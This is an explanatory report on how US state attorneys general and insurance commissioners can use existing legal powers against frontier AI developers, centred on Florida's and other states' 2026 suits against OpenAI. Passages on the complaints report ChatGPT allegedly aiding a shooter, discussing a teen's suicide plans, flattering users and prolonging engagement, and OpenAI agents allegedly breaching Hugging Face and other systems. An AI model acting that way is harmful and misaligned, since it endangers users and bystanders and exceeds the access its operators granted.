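# What State Attorneys General and Insurance Regulators Can Legally Do About Frontier AI

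## State enforcers and their existing powers

A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, and an insurance commissioner regulates the insurance companies that do business there. Both hold older powers that can apply to a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) or the businesses around it. Neither office exists to regulate artificial intelligence, and no state requires a general licence to develop it. In 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Texas, California and a group of eight states used their powers against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

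These powers apply to AI because the statutes behind them cover kinds of conduct without specifying a technology. The consumer section of the New York General Business Law, *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026), covers "any business, trade or commerce" in the state, which includes a Californian company selling chatbot subscriptions to New Yorkers. Insurance law is similarly general, so an insurer that rewrites a policy to address AI must follow the rules that govern the rest of its wording. Officials can therefore usually act without waiting for a legislature. What they must prove, and what a court can order, depends on the power they use.

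### The attorney general

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses by secret ballot in Maine, and the state Supreme Court chooses in Tennessee. An elected attorney general does not owe the job to the governor, may belong to the other party, and can bring a case that the governor would rather avoid.

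State attorneys general do much more than protect consumers. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists advising state agencies, defending the state in court, prosecuting serious crimes, bringing civil suits for the state and representing the public's interest in charitable trusts. That last duty became important for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit.

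The main tool against companies, though, is the UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (Cox, Widman and Totten, 2018) traces these laws to 1938, when Congress banned such practices and gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the power to enforce the ban. Older contract and tort remedies had worked poorly against fraud in a more complicated market. States began to pass their own versions in the 1960s, partly because they worried that industry had captured its federal regulators, and by 1981 every state had one. The attorney general is the only public enforcer in most states. The exceptions in 2018 were Utah, which gave the power to a division of its commerce department; Hawaii and Wisconsin, which divided it between the attorney general and an agency; and Connecticut, where a consumer protection commissioner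 decided whether to sue and the attorney general argued the case.

### Deceptive acts and unfair acts

Many state laws copy the federal wording, and the federal tests are the usual starting point for interpreting them. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

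Each element is easier to meet than it may sound. The enforcer does not have to show that the statement actually fooled anyone. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the elderly, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because the standard is the overall impression the advertisement leaves.

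A developer's claim that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, when its own tests suggest otherwise, closely fits the Federal Trade Commission's test for deception because it is an express safety claim aimed at a young audience. "Our most brilliant model yet" probably does not fit, since the commission generally does not pursue boasts that ordinary buyers discount. Omissions are harder to challenge. They count as deceptive when they make the company's statements or the sale itself misleading, and the commission's policy statement is explicit that leaving out useful information is not always deceptive. An attorney general therefore has more material for a deception claim against a developer that says a great deal about its safety work than against one that says nothing.

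An act can be unfair regardless of what the company said about it. Under the federal definition, which the FTC (2025) repeats in a memo about its authority, an act is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because the definition covers acts that are "likely to cause" injury, an enforcer can act before the injury happens. The weighing of benefits helps the defendant, and a company whose general-purpose model has a very large number of satisfied users will have many benefits to cite.

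New York's version goes further than the federal one. Since 17 February 2026, the New York General Business Law has counted substantial injury to people who are not consumers. This could matter for AI because the person harmed may never have used the product, such as the victim of a fraud committed with a chatbot's help. The same amendment bans "abusive" acts, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a person's poor understanding of a product's risks or reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests. The wording is new in New York, and it is uncertain how far it applies to a chatbot that people treat as an adviser.

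State consumer protection laws differ considerably. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, compared the statutes of all fifty states for the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that advocates stronger ones. She found that 45 states and the District of Columbia had a broad ban on deception that both consumers and a state agency could enforce. Six states had no general ban on unfair or unconscionable practices: Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia. Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required the state to prove, in all or many cases, that the business acted knowingly or intentionally. Legislatures have changed some of these laws since 2018. New York's main consumer statute, for example, banned only deception until the recent amendment. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers*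 (2026) notes that the change brought the statute into line with those of most other states.

A statute's exemptions can matter more than its definitions. Courts in Michigan and Rhode Island read an exception for regulator-authorised conduct so broadly that it exempted whole regulated industries. In one Rhode Island case Carter describes, a bank escaped a claim over its "fixed" credit card rate simply because a federal agency supervised it. In most states no authority licenses frontier developers, so they have a weaker claim to this kind of exemption than banks do. A state that began to regulate AI in detail might strengthen that claim.

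In 28 states and the District of Columbia, an agency could also make rules declaring specific practices unfair or deceptive. In principle, some attorneys general could use this power to write a rule about safety claims for AI products, for example, but several states have barely used it. Carter reports that Mississippi had never adopted a rule and that Florida repealed most of its rules in 1996.

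### From complaint to court order

A case usually starts with complaints from the public, a news report or an incident. The office then decides whether the case is worth the staff time. In *Consumer Protection*, a chapter for the attorneys general's association, Stempson (2018) lists what offices weigh: how many people the practice affects, whether they are vulnerable, how the case might affect state law, and whether the publicity would educate people. She put the size of consumer protection divisions at two to 45 people, so even the largest would be small compared with the legal resources of a leading AI company.

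The next step is often a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony that an attorney general can issue before filing suit. Some states, including New York, call it a subpoena. Many attorneys general can also demand sworn statements and written answers to questions. The office can therefore ask how a company tested a model and who approved its release, which is useful when the company's files may not make that clear. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law course text from October 2026, notes that few civil litigants have a comparable power. An ordinary plaintiff normally has to file a lawsuit before demanding evidence. The attorney general does not need a judge's approval to send the demand, or the "probable cause" that police need for a search warrant. A company can object, and if it refuses to comply, the state generally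 has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Many investigations end in a settlement, and Stempson describes two forms. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises to change its conduct and the state files no complaint, although many states require the office to file the promise in court. Breaking the promise is typically prima facie evidence of a violation, which proves the state's case unless the company rebuts it. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the agreement, and a court adopts the terms. A company that breaks a decree risks contempt of court.

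States often work together, with a few leading and the rest signing on. In 2013, 30 attorneys general settled with Toyota over sudden acceleration in its cars, obtaining $29 million, restitution for consumers and a ban on reselling vehicles with safety defects. The settlement is a useful precedent for AI because the states used consumer law to change how a company handled a dangerous product. Each state normally files its own version of a settlement in its own courts, so the company must comply with each one separately.

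If talks fail, the attorney general sues. New York requires five business days' notice first, unless the office seeks emergency relief and finds that notice would be against the public interest. The state can then ask for three main remedies.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a temporary injunction applies while the case is pending. Every state lets its enforcer seek injunctions. New York's statute allows a suit against a company that is only "about to engage in" a banned practice, so a court there can act before any harm occurs. Of the remedies available for frontier AI, injunctions have the most potential and the least certain limits. Courts routinely order companies to stop an advertisement, but Florida has asked a court to go further and halt new models.

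Restitution requires a company to return money it took from consumers. Carter found that the enforcer in every state can also seek it. It suits a case about misleading subscriptions better than one about physical danger, where the money paid may be trivial compared with the injury.

Civil penalties are payments to the state on top of restitution. In 2018 Rhode Island allowed none for a first violation, while Maryland, Missouri, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and the District of Columbia capped them at $1,000. Alaska allowed $25,000, Iowa $40,000, and Illinois up to $50,000 where the state showed intent to defraud. The total also depends on what a court counts as one violation. At $1,000 per violation, a practice that affected a million users could cost a company $1 billion if each user is a separate violation, but $1,000 if the whole practice is a single one.

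Business groups have long objected to this system. As Cox and colleagues summarise the complaint, attorneys general invent theories of liability that no company could have foreseen, press their targets into settling, and so write rules for an entire industry behind closed doors, which is a legislature's job. The complaint has some force for AI, because there is no agreed standard for "reasonable" safety work and a single settlement could become one. But these laws are deliberately vague, since a closed list of forbidden tricks written decades ago would have missed chatbots. An attorney general who overreaches can also lose, sometimes expensively. Washington's attorney general had to pay $4.2 million in fees in a consumer case, according to a 2023 report on Open Casebook's reading list.

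### Suing on behalf of everyone

Private plaintiffs suing under consumer law usually have to show a personal loss, and in some states they must also show that they relied on the false statement. New York lets them sue under its consumer law only if a deceptive act injured them, for actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. They cannot use that law to sue over unfair or abusive acts. Carter counted 21 states where a consumer with an intangible injury, such as a loss of privacy, could not sue under the state's consumer statute.

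Open Casebook explains that UDAP laws generally relieved attorneys general of the need to prove intent or reliance, though some states, including Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming, have exceptions on intent. The general rule follows from the deception test, which depends on whether a statement is likely to mislead. Someone who uses a free chatbot has paid nothing and may struggle to show a financial loss. An attorney general doesn't need to show one to seek an injunction, but a claim for restitution still has to identify money that the company obtained.

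Attorneys general can also sue under an older doctrine, parens patriae ("parent of the country"), to protect the well-being of a state's residents as a whole. The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982). The state must have an interest of its own, such as the physical or economic health of its population in general. It cannot sue only on behalf of particular people who could sue for themselves. The injury must reach a substantial part of the population, but indirect effects count. The Court let Puerto Rico sue Virginia apple growers over 787 farm jobs, even though the island had close to three million people.

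That reasoning suits harms that spread thinly across many people or fall on bystanders, as many feared AI harms would. But parens patriae only gives the state standing to sue, and the state must still identify a law that the defendant broke. In their own state's courts, attorneys general can often rely on the UDAP statute for both, since it gives them enforcement authority and defines the prohibited conduct.

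### The insurance commissioner

Insurance commissioners have a narrower job than attorneys general and usually a closer tie to the governor. Ballotpedia's *Insurance Commissioner* counts 11 states that elect theirs and 39 that appoint them. The governor appoints the commissioner in 37 of those 39 states, and a multimember commission does so in New Mexico and Virginia. KFF's *State Insurance Commissioners* (2026) lists eight Republicans and three Democrats among the elected commissioners. An appointed commissioner's term may be tied to the governor's, as it is in Alabama according to *Organization of State Insurance Departments* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC also drafts model rules, which are binding only in states that adopt them.

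Most states have had insurance departments since the late nineteenth century, and Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. An insurance commissioner has four main tools.

The first is licensing. An insurer needs a state's permission to operate there as an "admitted" company, and the agents who sell its policies need licences too. The commissioner can suspend or revoke a licence, so insurers have reason to comply even with informal requests. Attorneys general have no equivalent power over AI developers.

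Commissioners also review what insurers sell and what they charge. Insurers submit their policy wording to the state in form filings, and their prices, with the reasons for them, in rate filings. The NAIC says the regulators' task is to make sure both comply with state law. Some filings need approval before the insurer can use them, while others take effect at once and the commissioner can object later. Rates generally must not be excessive, too low to cover expected claims, or unfairly discriminatory. This standard is difficult to apply to AI liability because there are few past claims from which to calculate a price.

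State review of policy forms and rates has a large gap. Surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks, mostly don't have to file either, and many states also relax the rules for big commercial customers. A frontier developer is both an unusual risk and a big customer, so commissioners may be least likely to see the policies that matter most to it. A small business that uses someone else's model is more likely to hold a policy whose wording the state has reviewed.

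In a market conduct examination, examiners review how an insurer treats its customers by going through its files on sales, pricing, claims and complaints. They can follow up with orders and fines. If an insurer uses an AI model to decide claims, examiners can ask the insurer to explain the decisions. Because the insurer holds the licence, blaming the vendor's software is unlikely to satisfy them.

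The last tool, solvency supervision, is meant to ensure that insurers can pay what they owe. Insurers must submit regular accounts and hold capital in proportion to their risks. If an insurer's capital falls too low, the commissioner can demand a recovery plan and eventually ask a court for control of the company. AI could threaten the solvency of an insurer that covered thousands of businesses relying on the same model, since one fault might lead them all to file claims at once.

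All four tools act on insurers, so a commissioner cannot use them to order a developer to delay a model or run another safety test. They put indirect pressure on developers through the price and terms of the cover that developers and their customers can buy, and through the questions insurers must ask their software suppliers in order to answer the state. If a developer starts to sell insurance itself, it would need a licence, and the tools would then apply to it directly. A developer that supplies an insurer is less exposed than a licensed insurer, but its customer's regulator may want documents it would rather keep private.

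In 2018, by Carter's count, 21 states exempted insurers completely or almost completely from their UDAP laws, and seven more exempted them in part. In those states, a complaint about an insurer's use of AI may go to the insurance commissioner, while a complaint about the developer's claims for the same product goes to the attorney general.

### Preemption

Federal law can take away any of these powers through preemption, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption takes three forms. Express preemption applies when Congress says in a statute that states may not regulate something. Conflict preemption applies, even without a stated ban, when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress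 left no room for state law. Preemption can block some claims under a general consumer law and leave the rest of the law in force. In 2020, for example, a federal appeals court held in *Critcher v. L'Oreal* that federal cosmetics law blocked a packaging claim brought under New York's consumer law. The New York General Business Law also gives a company a complete defence if its conduct is subject to a federal agency's rules and complies with them, so a federal AI rule could protect a developer there even if it preempted nothing.

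## Florida's suit against OpenAI and its request to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also mentioned a separate criminal investigation, which state prosecutors opened after reading a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The civil suit brings claims under Florida's UDAP law and the common law. None of these claims depends on a statute written for AI. The suit names five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation that governs the group, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

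### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of telling families that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. The state says that millions of people in Florida use ChatGPT, including tens of thousands of children under 13. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", but the state says that the free version had no age check and that parents could receive alerts only if the family had chosen to link its accounts.

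Several of the allegations concern deaths. In April 2025 a student killed two people at Florida State University. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the shooting, how to operate his handgun. The state also cites the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with the chatbot at length, and deaths in Texas, Maine and British Columbia. The cases outside Florida may help show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but they are not injuries to Floridians.

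Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 release of its GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google, cutting months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the risk of AI turning against people, but allegedly gave the team only 1% or 2%. These allegations may matter more to a deception claim than the deaths do, because they bear on what the company knew when it advertised its safety work.

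The evidence is mostly second-hand so far. The complaint's footnotes cite news articles, academic studies, private lawsuits and OpenAI's web pages, and many of the claims about Altman come from one *New Yorker* article. Florida will need documents and testimony from OpenAI to prove much of what it alleges.

The state brings ten counts. Four rely on Florida's UDAP law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and accuse the defendants of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and of collecting children's data in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Public nuisance is also the central doctrine in California's November suit.

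Florida brought so many counts partly because its UDAP law does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, so the state needs other law if it wants damages for the shootings and suicides. Of the UDAP counts, the deception count looks strongest because it rests on express safety claims aimed at parents, and Florida does not have to prove that anyone relied on them.

The other consumer counts have weaknesses. Florida's own definition of unconscionability requires contract terms that unreasonably favour one side, but the state points mainly to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards. The COPPA count requires OpenAI to have had "actual knowledge" that it was collecting data from children under 13. Florida infers that knowledge partly from widespread reporting that children use chatbots, which a court may find too general. The separate fraud count does require reliance, and the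 state names no Floridian who relied on OpenAI's claims.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The design and warning counts use strict liability, which makes a seller responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Florida pleads two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Florida argues that nobody expects a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm. The second test compares the design's dangers with its benefits, and under this test Florida also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design.

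The proposed alternatives are a chatbot without the harmful features and a company that listens to its safety researchers. Removing harmful features is plausible for something like ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree with users, which OpenAI could weaken while keeping the product. Listening to safety researchers is better management, so a court may want to know what the resulting chatbot would have done differently.

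For the warning count, Florida must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn users adequately. Florida must also prove causation on both counts. This will be hard in the shooting cases, because a person decided to kill and OpenAI can argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere.

The strict liability counts assume that ChatGPT is a "product". Strict liability developed for manufactured goods, and courts usually apply negligence to services. They have also been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even though the printed book is one. ChatGPT resembles a manufactured good, a service and the ideas in a book. Florida calls it a "product" in the strict liability counts but an "online service" in the COPPA count, because COPPA covers websites and online services. Both labels can be correct under different laws, but OpenAI's lawyers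 will probably cite the "online service" label to argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's death, but only so far as they concerned defects in the chatbot app, not the ideas or expression in it. Applied to ChatGPT, that distinction would treat a missing age check as a design matter and an explanation of how a handgun works as closer to content. The decision came early in the case and does not bind a state judge in Highlands County. If that judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, Florida can still pursue negligence, but it will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

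States also rarely bring these claims. The plaintiff in a product case is normally the injured person or a relative, and the widow of one of the men killed at Florida State has filed her own suit. Florida instead claims damage to the "general public". Costs to public health or policing might give the state the separate interest that the *Snapp* decision requires. Florida alleges "severe economic costs" in its nuisance count but gives no figure, so its claim for tort damages is hard to assess.

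### Altman's personal liability

Under consumer protection law, courts generally hold executives liable for a company's unlawful practice only if they took part in it directly or had the authority to control it. This rule comes from Federal Trade Commission cases, in which courts also look for some knowledge of the deception before ordering an individual to pay. Florida's UDAP law helps the state because its penalties apply to any person who willfully breaks it.

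The Florida Attorney General therefore tries to connect Altman to particular decisions. The state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, directed safety policy, and overruled the staff who wanted longer tests of GPT-4o. If witnesses or documents confirm that he overruled the staff, Florida will have good evidence of direct participation. The many pages about his conduct at earlier companies are much less useful because they contain little about what he did to consumers in Florida.

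Altman lives in California, so Florida must also show that its court has personal jurisdiction over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that work an executive does outside Florida on a company's behalf generally does not give the state's courts that jurisdiction, though it left room for cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. Nine of the ten counts name Altman, but the fraudulent misrepresentation count, which might have fit the exception best, does not. Florida will probably have to rely on its claim that he approved deceptive conduct aimed at the state.

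### How large the penalties could be

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its UDAP law. To prove that a violation was willful, the state only has to show that the defendant should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive. It is harder to decide what counts as one violation. The table compares the maximum penalties under four ways of counting with OpenAI's annualized revenue, which *The Wall Street Journal* put at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The user numbers are the lowest that fit the state's references to "millions" and "tens of thousands", and the numbers of advertisements and conversations are hypothetical.

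| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty | Share of annualized revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An advertisement | 100 | $1 million | 0.002% |
| A user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million | 0.4% |
| Any Florida user | 2 million | $20 billion | 40% |
| A conversation, at 50 per user | 100 million | $1 trillion | 2,000% |

The maximum penalty is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue if the court treats each advertisement as a violation, and nearly five months' worth if it treats each user as one. The unit may also differ between claims. For example, a child is a natural unit for the COPPA claim, while the deception claim could support counting either advertisements or the people who saw them.

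No court is likely to award $1 trillion. The $10,000 penalty is a maximum, the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and most conversations with ChatGPT are harmless. A state that counted conversations would probably have to identify the ones that involved an unfair or deceptive act. If one in 10,000 of the 100 million conversations did, the maximum total would fall to $100 million.

### To federal court and back

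Before any judge considered these claims, OpenAI moved the case to federal court, a step called removal. A defendant can usually do this only if the plaintiff could have filed there. Many disputes between citizens of different states qualify, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI had to find a question of federal law. It pointed to the suit's references to COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

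Florida had anticipated the argument in its complaint, where it disclaimed every federal claim and explained that it cited federal statutes only to show public policy and standards of conduct. On 10 July it asked Cannon to remand the case (send it back to state court) and to make OpenAI pay the state's costs and legal fees from the removal, which Florida said had no reasonable basis.

A federal judge granted Florida's request to return the suit to state court, Mealey's reported on 10 September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law. She also found that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that rare doctrine, courts treat a state claim as federal from the start because Congress has replaced state law on the subject. OpenAI can still argue in state court that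 federal law blocks some of Florida's claims under ordinary preemption.

The decision does not bind other federal judges, but it gives other attorneys general an example to follow. They can cite a federal standard as evidence of unfairness and still have a good chance of staying in state court. Even so, the dispute took up most of the summer.

### The request of 28 September

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. The most ambitious term would stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, according to Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes these as third-party guardrails and adds that the order would cover Altman too. Stan lists several further requests. The order would:

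- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language;
- stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The June complaint specifically requested the limits on children's data and on misleading safety claims. It did not ask the court to ban all minors or to halt model development.

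Between June and September, the public learned much more about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The motion cites a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as well as attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also relies on a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

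Florida also relies on OpenAI's own warnings. Altman had spoken publicly about slowing down, and OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote. OpenAI responded in a statement to Walker and Lotz that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company can consistently support a rule for everyone and oppose an order that leaves its competitors free to continue.

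On 18 November, Digital Policy Alert's online record of the case, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the motion as "under deliberation" and showed no ruling.

### Could a state judge grant it?

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, an applicant must normally show that it is substantially likely to win the case, that there would be irreparable harm without the order, that money or another remedy would not be adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when the government sues to enforce a statute, which would help Uthmeier. The judge can also excuse the state from posting the bond that a private applicant would have to provide against the other side's losses, which could be enormous if the order halted frontier development.

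Florida's main difficulty is showing a likelihood of success, because winning its existing claims would not clearly entitle it to a halt. Its UDAP law covers "trade or commerce", which the statute defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something. Training a model in California is none of these until OpenAI offers the model to someone. But Florida alleged that OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate testing, so the judge could plausibly require tests before a new model reaches Floridians. The complaint is about what a chatbot told consumers, so Florida may also need to amend it to use the evidence about agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

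Another problem is that a halt on new models would apply outside Florida. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes a request to limit how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida, but OpenAI cannot stop building a model only for Florida. Although a court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to act elsewhere, one county judge would in effect be setting OpenAI's worldwide development schedule. OpenAI would also have defences under the First Amendment, Section 230 (which protects online services from liability for other people's content) and the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce.

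OpenAI's pause in training supports arguments on both sides. Florida can argue that an order would impose little burden on the company, and that a voluntary pause could end at any time. OpenAI can reply that there is no emergency because it has already stopped training.

### Could the judge police it?

An injunction must describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail so that the defendant knows what would put it in contempt. The judge would have to define "independent guardrails," including who counts as independent and what tests a model must pass, and decide whether an update to an existing model makes it a new one.

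Courts have been more willing to restrain OpenAI when the request was narrow. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to make the company cut off one ChatGPT user and ensure that he had not opened new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). The court ordered OpenAI to block his access for three weeks (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, 2026). OpenAI could comply by disabling an account, and a judge could easily check whether it had. When Elon Musk tried to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, a federal judge criticised his filings as vague and broad and indicated that she would probably refuse (Law360, *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*, 2025).

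Enforcing a court order usually depends on the other side noticing a breach and proving it. In 2025 the startup IYO accused OpenAI and Altman of violating an order against using the name "io", but the judge found that IYO had not shown a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dodges Sanctions for Website Post in 'io' Trademark Suit* (2025). That dispute concerned a post on a public website, whereas Uthmeier's office would have no obvious way to see a training run inside a data centre.

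The judge could deal with this by requiring sworn reports from OpenAI or appointing a technical expert with access to its systems, but such supervision would be slow and contentious if OpenAI opposed it. The more modest terms would need much less supervision. State investigators could, for instance, test whether ChatGPT lets a 12-year-old open an account, or read the safety claims on OpenAI's website.

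On the present record, I would expect a judge to be much more receptive to those terms than to a halt.

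## The deception and unfairness suits of October 2026

Texas used its consumer protection law against an AI company two years before it sued OpenAI. In September 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a generative AI product for summarising patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

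Pieces signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance. If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check the claim. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably know of. Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

No court ruled on the state's theory, so other companies can still contest it. Pieces' claim was also unusually easy to check, because an investigator can count errors and compare the result with the advertised rate. OpenAI has mostly described ChatGPT's safety in words rather than numbers, so nine states now have to persuade judges that those descriptions were specific enough to be false.

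### Nine suits in nine courts

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight states have the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. Texas sued on 23 October, also naming Sam Altman as a defendant. His personal liability raises much the same issues there as in Florida.

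All nine states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege, for example, that it encouraged suicide and helped people plan violence. The October 14 complaints also cover the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The table shows where each case is and what Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*) and other observers have reported about the claims.

| State | Court | Reported claims |
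|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Five counts under consumer protection law |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Consumer protection law, a children's and teens' privacy law, and common-law claims including negligence, public nuisance and defective design |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Consumer protection law |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Consumer protection law, with a separate count on the testing of agents and higher penalties for harm to older people |
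| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Consumer protection law |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Consumer protection law and a general privacy law |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Consumer protection law |
| Texas | Collin County District Court | Consumer protection law and a children's online safety law |
| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | Consumer protection law |

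### Why the states sued separately

States have sued together in one court before. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Most of them filed one joint case in federal court, which they could do partly because they brought claims under COPPA, which lets states sue in federal court.

This time the attorneys general wanted state courts. Iowa's Brenna Bird said separate suits let each of them use their own state's consumer law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's Mike Hilgers said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury that decides how the state was harmed. Judges normally decide whether to grant an injunction, so local juries will probably matter more for penalties and damages than for the most ambitious injunctions.

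Separate state suits also have tactical advantages. A state that pleads only state law has a good chance of staying out of federal court, as Florida's success in September suggests. If one state loses, the others can carry on because they were not parties to its case. A finding against OpenAI, however, may help the other states, since some states let a plaintiff rely on an issue that the defendant has already lost elsewhere. California's courts have grouped many of the private lawsuits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, but no court can do that for cases in nine state systems. OpenAI could therefore face nine inconsistent orders about the same product.

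Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach gave a political reason for suing. He said members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills on the subject, most of which had not even received a committee vote, and he called it "foolish" to wait.

### The orders they want

The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions, some of which would limit OpenAI's research. Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to Stan (2026) in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. It also wants the court to prohibit self-improving models unless OpenAI first shows that their behaviour will match human values.

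The second request would be very hard to turn into an enforceable order. Researchers have no accepted test for whether a model will act in line with human values, and people disagree about which values those are. The judge would also have to define self-improvement when developers routinely use existing models to help build new ones. A halt to testing would also keep developers from finding out whether their safeguards work. Arkansas would need to distinguish tests that put outsiders at risk from tests that reduce the risk.

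Texas asks for a narrower and more practical limit. Its proposed order would bar OpenAI from releasing a new model to Texas users until "an independent third-party evaluator, approved by the Court" had reviewed its guardrails and approved the release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI could comply by keeping the model out of Texas, so the judge would not have to supervise work in California. Offering a model to Texans is also plainly trade, though training or testing one may not be. The order would still create a kind of licence for new models that the Texas legislature never enacted, and the court would have to specify what the evaluator should look for.

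Texas also wants to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) adds that Texas wants the chatbot to stop giving advice on suicide, eating disorders and violence. A state investigator could test compliance with those terms from an ordinary account.

### Arizona's strongest count: false statements about safety

Arizona relies entirely on its Consumer Fraud Act, so its five counts are a good indication of how far consumer law alone can go. The act bans deceptive and unfair practices in connection with the sale or advertisement of goods and services. It lets courts use federal interpretations as a guide, so the federal tests for deception and unfairness apply fairly directly.

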